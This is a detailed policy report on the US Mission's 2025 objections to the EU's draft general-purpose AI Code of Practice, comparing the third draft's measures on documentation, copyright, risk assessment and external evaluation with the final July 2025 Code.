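# US government objections to the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice (2025)

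## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the draft Code of March 2025

In April 2025 the US Mission to the European Union wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and several European governments to oppose the third draft of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which had appeared on 11 March. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter. It missed its legal deadline of 2 May and published the final Code on 10 July 2025.

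### The AI Act and the place of the Code

The Code exists because of the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. One chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider", wherever it is headquartered. Many of the largest providers are American.

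Article 53 sets four duties for all providers of general-purpose AI models, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must also give information to "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The other two duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

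Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists in its analysis of the Code: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against digital and physical intrusion.

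These articles are short, and Article 55 does not specify how long an evaluation should last, which risks it should cover or who should carry it out. The closest guidance on who should do it is in recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A company reading the Act alone would know that it had to evaluate its model but have to guess what the AI Office would accept.

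Codes of practice are meant to fill that gap. Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating them, and required them to be ready by 2 May 2025. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could lay down common rules itself through binding implementing acts. If the Code had been stopped, companies would therefore still have had obligations, either under the text of the Act alone or under rules the Commission had written without their involvement.

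Spring 2025 was tense because the duties would apply within months. They took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Jones Day warned, in an article that Mondaq republished, that private parties could sue over non-compliance even before enforcement began.

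### Why a voluntary Code matters

Signing the Code is voluntary. Marcelin and Apraxine, of the European Parliament's research service, call it non-binding in *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025). Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign, but signing changes how they prove that they have met them.

Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) exists. A provider that follows neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55 has a parallel rule for models with systemic risk. Signing a code that the regulator has already examined therefore spares a provider from building its own case and waiting to see whether the regulator agrees. CSET describes the advantage as less administrative burden and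 more legal certainty. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The advantage is limited because only a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption that it conforms to the Act. Point (d) of the third draft's preamble states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". However, the Commission can approve a code by implementing act and so give it "general validity" across the EU. Marcelin and Apraxine note that experts from the member states can vote the proposal down under this procedure. Signing is voluntary, but that word understates the pressure on providers to follow a code that the regulator intends to use as its yardstick.

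### How the experts drafted it

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, not the Commission itself, wrote the drafts. The AI Office appointed them for their expertise and because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They ran four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical mitigation, and governance. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of member states and observers from outside Europe.

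The Code was drafted quickly for a text of this complexity. An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The first draft followed in mid-November, and the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave participants until 28 November to comment. That survey drew 354 submissions. The second draft came out on 19 December, and its survey drew 336. The third draft slipped from mid-February to 11 March, with comments due by 30 March.

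Civil society groups pressed for stricter and more detailed obligations, while companies replied that some measures were unworkable or went beyond the Act that the Code was supposed to implement. Companies were making the second complaint well before any government put it in a letter. Laura Caroli's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the second draft, put industry at roughly 20% of participants. Caroli was sympathetic to much of the drafters' work but warned that a process run "against" industry would leave the Code without legitimacy.

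### What the third draft contained

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 18 commitments, each with numbered measures that state what a signatory would do. Two of the commitments apply to all providers, and the other 16 apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, which the drafters assumed would be few.

| Part of the draft | Commitments | What a signatory would take on |
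|---|---|---|
| Transparency | I.1 | Document each model and share the information |
| Copyright | I.2 | Adopt and apply a copyright policy |
| Safety framework | II.1 | Set out in advance how the company handles systemic risk |
| Risk assessment | II.2–II.5 | Identify and analyse risks, then decide whether they are acceptable |
| Technical mitigation | II.6–II.7 | Add safeguards and protect the model from theft |
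| Governance | II.8–II.16 | Report to the AI Office, use external assessors, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, publish safety information |

The chairs wrote that the March draft lacked "the level of clarity and coherence" they expected of the final version. They had already dropped the second draft's key performance indicators, partly because companies could have gamed them.

**Documentation.** Under Measure I.1.1, a signatory would fill in a standard Model Documentation Form for each model and keep old versions until ten years after withdrawing the model from the market. The form, which the European Commission published with the draft, covers the model's architecture and size, the sources of its training data, and the computation and energy used in training. Many answers are brief. For example, the recommended length for describing the training process is 200 words. Marks beside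 each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

Under Measure I.1.2, downstream providers would receive the information intended for them without having to ask. The authorities would have to request information, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and limit it to what they strictly needed. The draft encouraged publication but did not require it, and the Act's confidentiality rules would cover trade secrets. Measure I.1.3 concerns the quality and security of the records. Models with systemic risk required considerably more documentation, above all a Safety and Security Model Report (Commitment II.8), which the AI Office would receive unredacted no later than the model's release (Measure II.14.4).

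**Copyright.** EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and most of the copyright section is about respecting that opt-out. Its six measures are:

- I.2.1: draw up and implement a copyright policy in a single document;
- I.2.2: do not circumvent paywalls and similar barriers when crawling the web, and make reasonable efforts to avoid sites that EU authorities or courts recognise as piracy domains;
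- I.2.3: obey robots.txt, the file in which website owners list what crawlers should leave alone, and make best efforts to honour other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
- I.2.4: make reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers that respected robots.txt collected the datasets obtained from others;
- I.2.5: make reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising works so thoroughly that it repeatedly produces infringing output, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of service;
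- I.2.6: name a contact point and accept complaints from rightsholders.

Much of this requires effort rather than a particular result, and Measure I.2.4 expressly does not involve checking acquired data work by work. Both rightsholders and providers were dissatisfied. Marcelin and Apraxine report that rightsholders wanted strict technical measures, while providers wanted more freedom; rightsholders also considered robots.txt too blunt but had not agreed on a replacement.

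Measure II.3.1 determines which systemic risks a company must examine. Four are compulsory under Appendix 1.1: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee or control an autonomous model. Appendix 1.2 gives a longer list of risks for potential consideration, including discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, harm to democratic processes and damage to the environment. A company would have to examine one of these only if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and the company could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it as a systemic risk.

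The drafters had shortened the compulsory list of risks since December, arguing that other laws or other parts of the AI Act dealt better with some of those they removed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, cited the shorter list as one of the ways the draft had become "considerably diluted".

Measure II.1.2 would require a signatory to define measurable tiers for each compulsory risk in advance, including at least one tier it considered unacceptable. The draft gives the example of a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no higher cost than human experts. If a model's risk was unacceptable, the signatory would have to add safeguards or keep the model off the market (Measure II.5.2). The signatory would set these tiers itself but would have to justify them.

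The duties on security and incident reporting were more prescriptive. Measures II.7.1 to II.7.5 set a minimum security level of "SL3" on a scale from the research organisation RAND. This level aims to stop well-resourced attackers short of state level. Measure II.12.3 gave deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

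The most disputed part of the draft was Commitment II.11, on testing by qualified people independent of the developer. From 2 November 2025, Measure II.11.1 would require a signatory to obtain an independent external assessment before releasing a model, covering every systemic risk the signatory had identified. The draft exempted "safely derived" models, such as a compressed version of a model that had already been through the process (Measure II.4.2), and models at least as safe as one already on the market. A model would qualify for the second exemption only if the company foresaw no new risk scenarios and the model had no additional capabilities and no higher scores on the relevant benchmarks.

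In practice, a smaller or cheaper variant of a model could well qualify for an exemption under that test, but a model that set new records in a dangerous field could not. Companies are keenest to release these record-setting models quickly.

Under Measure II.4.11, assessors should get, where necessary, access to the model without its safeguards and to its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before answering. Access to the model's internal workings would depend on a case-by-case assessment, and companies were to grant the lowest level sufficient for rigorous work. The draft indicates that 20 business days would be enough for most evaluations. Under Measure II.11.2, companies would run a research programme after a model's release, with free access for qualifying outside researchers. Companies could not punish these researchers for good-faith testing or for publishing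 the results.

These requirements did not amount to a licence, because a company did not need the AI Office's approval to release a model and chose its own assessor. It could turn away assessors who would not protect its confidential information. If it made its best efforts and still found nobody suitable, it could release the model without the assessment, provided it counted the gap as extra uncertainty when it judged whether the risk was acceptable. The drafters had added the delay until November because companies doubted that enough competent evaluators existed.

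Even so, opinion on the measure was divided. Nine days after the draft came out, the think tank interface (2025) called stringent third-party assessment "vital" and the issue "fiercely contested". The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the risk list but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that tech industry bodies complained of "burdensome" external risk assessments and that their other main concerns were copyright and transparency.

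## What the US government asked for, and whether its objections hold

### What the press reported about the letter

The US Mission's letter is not public. Three news outlets described it, and they did not all have the same access to it.

The regulatory news service MLex was the first to report the letter, on 25 April. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) said that the Mission had written to the Commission and several European governments to say that the Code should not be adopted in its current form. A day later, Bloomberg published *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, 2025), which relied on people familiar with the matter. One of them said that the Mission had called the Code excessively burdensome, criticised the AI Act at large and offered EU officials the help of American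 technology experts. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter had arrived. The Mission and the White House did not immediately respond to questions.

The fullest account came on 29 April from Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, after MLex had seen a "detailed commentary" from the US side. Bertuzzi described an official démarche, a formal diplomatic message, asking the Commission to pause the implementation of the AI Act or at least to address the flaws in the Code. The commentary asked for five changes to the Code:

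- more flexibility;
- less prescriptive text;
- closer alignment with the AI Act;
- stronger protection of trade secrets;
- clarity about how the Code relates to EU copyright law.

Politico obtained the letter, and *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quoted a few phrases from it: the draft had "flaws", "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", and the Code needed improvement "to better enable AI innovation".

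The letter and the démarche are probably the same message, with the commentary attached, although no outlet says so. PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Steps Up Pressure On EU Digital Laws* (2025) names the State Department as the sender, which fits the other accounts because the Mission is part of the State Department.

The outlets differ more on whether Washington wanted the Code withdrawn or amended. Bloomberg's headline says the US was pressing Europe to "ditch" the rulebook, and Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, citing Bloomberg, says the US insisted on withdrawal. But the Bloomberg article itself describes opposition to the Code "in its current form", and the US listed five amendments, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only withdrawal.

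The accounts nearly agree on the pause. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a later version of the story, adds that the letter asked the EU to pause all implementation of the AI Act unless it addressed the issues the US had raised. In Bertuzzi's version, the US preferred a pause, with a corrected Code as the fallback. In both accounts, a sufficiently amended Code would have satisfied the request. Amending the Code was also easier than pausing the Act, which would have needed new legislation from the European Parliament and the member states because the Act itself fixes the dates on which its duties begin.

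The date of the letter is uncertain too. Bloomberg wrote on 26 April that the Mission had reached out "in the last few weeks", while Haeck dates the letter to late April. Both accounts can be right if the Mission sent the letter only days before MLex reported it, or if the Mission contacted different capitals at different times. Haeck describes the letter as feedback on the third draft, but if it went out in April, it missed the 30 March deadline for comments. As a diplomatic message, it also bypassed the survey that other participants had to use.

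The letter came during a wider dispute over EU technology law. In January, President Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the EU's tech regulations were "a form of taxation". In February, Vice President JD Vance warned at the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In the week the letter became public, the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under its digital competition rules, which a spokesman for the White House's National Security Council called "economic extortion". Even so, Haeck notes that the administration had said less in public about the AI rules than about the EU's social media and competition laws. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that some of the European lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act already feared the EU would weaken its rules for general-purpose AI under pressure from US companies and the Trump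 administration.

### Flexibility and prescription

The press accounts give the subjects of the five requests but not the measures the US government had in mind, so any match with the draft is an inference. The most useful guide is Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page paper that touches on all five subjects and cites measures by number. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 8 April.

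The request for flexibility most likely concerned the methods a company would have to use, possibly those in Measure II.4.11, on how evaluators get access to a model, and Measure II.4.14, on monitoring a model after release. Microsoft wanted both measures to allow more options. For example, it wanted outside experts to be able to contribute to a company's internal tests, or to report flaws through a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding them), rather than always receive deep access to the model. The argument for flexibility is reasonable because the science of evaluating models is young, and a method written into the Code in 2025 could soon be out of date.

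The drafters had partly anticipated this. Under one principle in the draft that the European Commission published, a less burdensome method should count as an improvement in the state of the art if a provider can show that it is at least as safe. However, the principle is in the drafting plan and not among the 18 commitments, so a signatory could not have counted on it.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, stress that a company could stay outside the Code and use its own methods, but would need to make an extensive effort to show that they are good enough. A company with a better method would therefore have good reason to want the Code itself to allow it. (Nemitz is a former principal adviser at the Commission, and Oueslati works on EU AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit.)

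The complaint that the Code was too prescriptive is easier to test because the draft contained some very specific demands. Microsoft objected to qualifications for internal evaluation teams, such as a PhD, arguing that nobody had shown they improved evaluations. It also objected to Measure II.9.2, under which a company would have had to submit capability forecasts, possible risks and mitigation plans four weeks after notifying the AI Office of a model with systemic risk. Microsoft said this would usually be before the company had finished training the model, let alone run the evaluations that show what it can do.

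The objection to the PhD is strong, but the one to Measure II.9.2 is weaker. A regulator has a reason to ask, before a model exists, what the company plans to do about a risk, and forecasts are useful for that even when they turn out wrong.

The chairs wrote that measures should be specific so that providers would have "a clear understanding" of how to meet them. This is a difficulty for the general complaint that the Code is "too prescriptive", because removing details to add flexibility would also remove some of the legal certainty that made signing attractive.

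Nemitz and Oueslati are more dismissive, arguing that companies habitually call new rules unfeasible and then comply. They cite Google, which first said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Their argument is a fair warning about claims that a measure is unfeasible, but it has less force against claims that a measure is pointless, since companies can comply with pointless measures too.

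Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector made the same complaint in an open letter. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, they called the third draft an "encouraging" but "still insufficient" step and found its reporting obligations too cumbersome.

### Alignment with the AI Act

The most direct legal objection in the quoted parts of the letter is that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". External evaluation is probably one of these elements. Microsoft, Google and the US Chamber of Commerce had all objected to it, and it is where the draft went furthest beyond the wording of the Act.

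Article 55 requires an evaluation that includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, but it does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 allows internal or external testing "as appropriate", whereas Measure II.11.1 of the draft would have made external assessment the default.

Microsoft read the recital as leaving the choice to the provider and concluded that a mandatory external assessment "goes beyond the scope of the AI Act". Earlier, when the first draft proposed independent testing before release, the technology news site The Decoder had also observed that the Act did not yet provide for such audits.

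There are two replies. First, recitals explain EU laws but are not binding, and this one does not specify who decides what is "appropriate". A code can reasonably settle that, since under Article 56 codes should cover procedures for assessing systemic risk. The drafters could say they had only specified when external testing is appropriate, namely when a model may be more dangerous than those already on the market. Second, the Code is voluntary, so a company that preferred internal testing could decline to sign it and instead defend its choice to the AI Office.

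The second reply is correct in law but leaves a practical problem. If signatories must do more than the Act requires, a company can save work by not signing, and a code that the largest providers avoid is of little use as a common standard. If the Commission judges non-signatories against that standard anyway, the extra requirement works like an obligation. The American objection is correct that the Act does not require external assessment in the way that the draft did. But it does not follow that the drafters acted unlawfully, because the Act leaves the method of evaluation open and a code has to fill that gap.

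Proposals for external assessment differed widely. Microsoft proposed that the Code merely encourage it, and only when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The largest developers would seldom have met the second condition, because they employ many of the world's experts on evaluating models. By contrast, interface wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only for a company that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, thought the draft's exemptions were already too generous.

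Other examples are less contested. The draft's documentation form covered the amount of computation a model uses when it runs, whereas the Act's list of required documentation covers only the computation used to train it. The draft also called for companies to track and report "near-misses", while Article 55 refers to serious incidents. Microsoft objected to both, and the wording of the Act supports its objections.

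Some European lawmakers thought the draft fell short of the Act. Haeck reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, was among those who opposed removing large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies must manage. Closer alignment with the Act could therefore have meant adding risks to that list as well as removing duties.

### Trade secrets

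The request for stronger trade-secret protection probably concerned the Model Documentation Form. Microsoft singled out three items: where the architecture of a model with systemic risk departs from standard designs, how many data points the developer used for training, and how it generated synthetic data (training data made by another model). A competitor could learn something valuable from each. Microsoft suggested that developers report ranges instead of exact figures for the data, and describe how design choices affect a model's behaviour instead of the choices themselves.

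The Act already protects this information. Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to everything providers hand over under Article 53, expressly including trade secrets. Article 55 does the same for models with systemic risk. Under Article 78, authorities may request only what is strictly necessary and must protect intellectual property and confidential business information. They must also have effective cybersecurity measures and delete data they no longer need. The form the European Commission published with the draft includes a notice that Article 78 applies.

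The Act also weakens part of the complaint about the form, because Annex XI already requires technical documentation to include a model's architecture and the number of data points. The draft added detail about unusual architecture and specified two significant figures for the number of data points, as in 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. A range would reveal less.

A practical worry remains, because a duty of confidentiality does not prevent a leak or a hack. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, complained that the first draft set no robust security measures for the AI Office, which would hold highly sensitive data. They also warned that companies might have to disclose trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones.

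The third draft's limits on requests for the form partly address this objection, but they did not cover the Safety and Security Model Report. External assessors might also get deeper access to a model than any official, and a company would have to protect itself against careless assessors mainly by contract or by refusing to work with them. The objection is therefore weak evidence that the law leaves trade secrets exposed, but it raises a stronger concern about how much sensitive material a new regulator should collect and how well it can guard that material.

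### Copyright

Bertuzzi reports that the fifth request was to clarify how the Code relates to EU copyright law. The most likely target is Measure I.2.3, on honouring opt-outs when crawling the web. Copyright matters to American companies because, under recital 106 of the Act, providers should have a policy that complies with EU copyright law even if they train their models elsewhere.

The US request for clarity on copyright had a real basis. According to a recital in the draft's copyright section, which the European Commission published, the section "in no way affects" the application and enforcement of EU copyright law, so following the code would not guarantee compliance with that law. Under Measure I.2.3, signatories would commit to honouring certain opt-outs, but authors and publishers would keep the right to opt out in any other "appropriate manner". A company could follow the measure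 fully and still infringe copyright by missing a valid opt-out in an unfamiliar format. The drafters could do little about this, because a voluntary code under the AI Act cannot change the Copyright Directive or determine which opt-outs courts treat as valid.

Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright problem* (2025) made a broader case against the measure. Bruegel is an economic think tank in Brussels, not an American company or lobby group. The paper said that opt-outs covered 25–30% of online content, a rising share, and that the many protocols for expressing them had little in common. It argued that honouring every opt-out would shrink the training data, and that buying licences from millions of rightsholders would be impractical. Bruegel blamed the underlying law and called for its revision.

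That argument assumes that training on a work does its owner no economic harm, which rightsholders dispute. Kroet (2025) reports in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that their main concern about the draft was that the Code's rules violated EU copyright law. Both sides had reason to find the text unclear, but they wanted it clarified in opposite directions.

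### How closely the requests matched company positions

Most of these objections predate the letter. The table compares the five requests with the two most detailed American business papers: the Chamber's December 2024 response to the first draft and Microsoft's April 2025 response to the third.

| Request reported by MLex | Heiber and Torres, US Chamber of Commerce | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| More flexibility | Not raised as a separate point | More freedom in external assessment and in monitoring after release |
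| Less prescription | "Excessive compliance burden" | Drop staff qualifications and early adequacy assessments |
| Alignment with the AI Act | Third-party testing and transparency duties go beyond the Act | Make external assessment optional; drop near-misses and running computation |
| Trade secrets | Too much disclosure; doubts about the AI Office's security | Remove or soften items in the documentation form |
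| Copyright | Not raised | Revise the opt-out rules |

In February, Meta and Google had made similar complaints about the second draft. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said the company would not sign it as it stood. A Google executive told Politico that the provisions on copyright and third-party testing went too far. Volpicelli and colleagues report both remarks.

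Companies had also said openly that they wanted Washington's help. Heiber and Torres urged American policymakers to take up the Code with their European counterparts. Kaplan said the US had an administration prepared to defend its technology companies, and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience". Two months later the administration intervened with a letter. Haeck, who had a copy, found that its list of objections echoed many of the concerns of US tech executives and lobbyists.

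This makes it very likely that company complaints shaped the letter, but it does not show that a company drafted it. Lawyers comparing the draft with the Act would find many of the same discrepancies independently, and Microsoft's paper is known to have gone to a German ministry, not to the US government. The objections do not seem to have begun with the Trump administration, since the Chamber published its criticism while Joe Biden was still president. An official in the AI Office told Kroet that the companies' attitude to the Code had not changed with the change of administration and that they remained "very proactive".

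Campaigners, the Commission and industry disagreed about how much influence the companies already had. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded in April that Big Tech had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunities. The tech lobby group CCIA told Haeck that model providers made up only 5% of the participants, though the Code was mainly about them. That share is a poor measure of influence, because providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

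The letter resembles industry papers, but its points could still be right, and not everyone in the field treated it as an attack. MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reports that a "top AI scientist" thought the drafters should read the letter as suggestions for improving the Code.

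## The EU response and the final Code of July 2025

### From the letter to the final text

The Commission said little in public about the letter. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed to Volpicelli and colleagues that the Commission had received it, and Agence Europe reported that the Commission would not back down on the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology policy, had already responded to American complaints by insisting that the EU applies its technology rules fairly and consistently to companies from any country, as Fortune reported in March. Her response addressed the charge that the EU singles out American firms, but not the five requests in the US commentary, which were about the content of the Code.

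The 2 May deadline passed without a final text. An official in the AI Office told Kroet that the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations. STM, an association of academic publishers, reported in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the AI Office spoke of "extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders". The survey on the third draft had closed on 30 March, so it is unclear what form the longer consultation took.

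Others explained the delay differently. On the day of the deadline, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* that the Commission wanted to align the Code with its coming guidelines on general-purpose AI and to win the support of the major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. Boniface de Champris of the tech lobby group CCIA blamed the drafting, telling Haeck that months had gone on debates outside the agreed scope of the AI Act, including one on a proposal that EU legislators had explicitly rejected. These accounts are compatible, since a company that wants changes also has a reason to ask for more time.

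By June the argument had spread from the Code to the Act. Virkkunen did not rule out postponing parts of the law if the supporting standards and guidance came too late, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and she later promised a decision by late August. Washington had asked for a pause in April, and Poland floated one at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June. The Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, and Airbus and the French developer Mistral AI signed an open letter that also asked for two years. IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025) reports that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP), attributed the talk of a pause partly to American-led pressure and partly to the Commission's own late guidance.

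Regnier ended the speculation on 4 July, when he told reporters that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. But IAPP reported that he based this refusal on the legal deadlines in the Act, and that the Commission was still considering whether to put off applying the Code until the end of 2025. Another spokesperson said all options remained open for a wider simplification of EU digital law later in the year.

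The Commission published the Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and invited every provider to sign (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, still had to assess the text. Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) gave 2 August as the planned decision date. The Commission and the member states later judged the Code adequate.

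### What the final Code contains

The final Code has 12 commitments, down from 18 in the third draft. One covers transparency, one covers copyright and ten cover safety and security, with a separate chapter for each subject. The safety and security chapter still applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's page about the Code.

The Transparency chapter changed least in structure. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, lists three measures that match the draft's: document the model, provide the relevant information, and keep the records accurate and secure. The final Code also kept the Model Documentation Form, and authorities must still give a legal basis when they request information from it, according to Andrews.

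The Copyright chapter keeps five of the draft's six subjects and drops the enquiries about datasets obtained from others.

The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its ten commitments:

1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework that describes how the company manages systemic risk.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model.
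3. Analyse those risks.
4. Decide whether they are acceptable.
5. Put safety mitigations in place.
6. Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access.
7. Send the AI Office a Model Report.
8. Assign responsibility for risk within the company.
9. Report serious incidents.
10. Keep further documentation and, where necessary, publish summaries.

The four risks that were compulsory in the draft, from cyber offence to loss of control, remain compulsory in the final Code as the "specified" risks of Appendix 1.4. Measure 2.1 also requires the company to list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The company then determines which of these are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a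 significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

**External evaluation.** Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full process or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The second is for a company that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. As in the draft, such a company must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer.

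Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

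The AI Office must follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act for everything it receives under the chapter. It gets the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Outside evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish.

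### How the final text differs from the third draft

For each of the five requests that Bertuzzi reported, the table compares the draft that the European Commission published in March with the final Code. The measures listed are the most likely targets of each request; the press did not name them.

| Reported US request | Third draft | Final Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flexibility | Evaluations up to the standard of a major conference or leading journal (II.4.5); security at RAND level SL3 or equivalent (II.7) | Evaluations must be valid and reproducible (Appendix 3.1); company sets its own Security Goal, within limits (6.1) | Lighter |
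| Less prescription | Required qualifications for evaluators (II.4.11); early assessment of each model (II.9.2); Model Report updated after material changes (II.8.7) | Qualifications only indicative (Appendix 3.4); no early assessment of each model; updates also due every six months for the most capable models (7.6) | Mostly lighter, but updates heavier |
| Alignment with the AI Act | External risk assessment before release (II.11.1); wider risks listed for potential consideration (II.3.1) | External model evaluation (Appendix 3.5); wider risks part of a required search (2.1) | External testing slightly lighter; risk search heavier |
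| Trade secrets | Unredacted Model Report (II.14.4); evaluators get the lowest level of access that is sufficient (II.4.11) | Report still unredacted, with an exception for national security law (7.7); evaluators get "adequate" access (Appendix 3.4) | Report much the same; access possibly heavier |
| Clarity on copyright | Best efforts on some opt-outs (I.2.3); enquiries about datasets from others (I.2.4); reasonable efforts against memorisation (I.2.5) | Opt-outs (1.3); no measure on datasets from others; technical safeguards against infringing output (1.4) | Datasets lighter; output heavier; opt-outs heavier, according to CCIA |

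The final Code kept external evaluation, probably the most contested duty, but narrowed it. Outsiders would have assessed the risks under the draft, whereas in the final text they evaluate the model and the company estimates the risk. The exemption for similar models also became easier to use, because a company may now disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a company could skip outside testing for cyber offence and still need it for biological weapons. The recommended search period for an evaluator, however, grew from two weeks to 20 business days. Because the duty remains, Washington's probable objection, that the Act does not require outside testing, still applies.

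The final Code gives companies more flexibility to choose which attackers they defend against, but their security goal must cover insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million to spend. It is stricter about security measures, which the draft presented as illustrations. A company must now adopt the listed measures or find alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Models less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download are exempt from the security requirements.

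The final Code reduced several other duties. Larger companies no longer commit to sharing their evaluation tools and best practices. Whistleblower protection was a separate commitment in the March draft, but became one example of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3. EU whistleblower law still applies.

In March the chairs dropped fixed six-monthly re-evaluation so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work", but the final text restored a similar cycle by requiring six-monthly report updates. A company can skip an update if the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is similarly safe or safer than a reference model. This change is hard to explain as a concession to either Washington or the companies.

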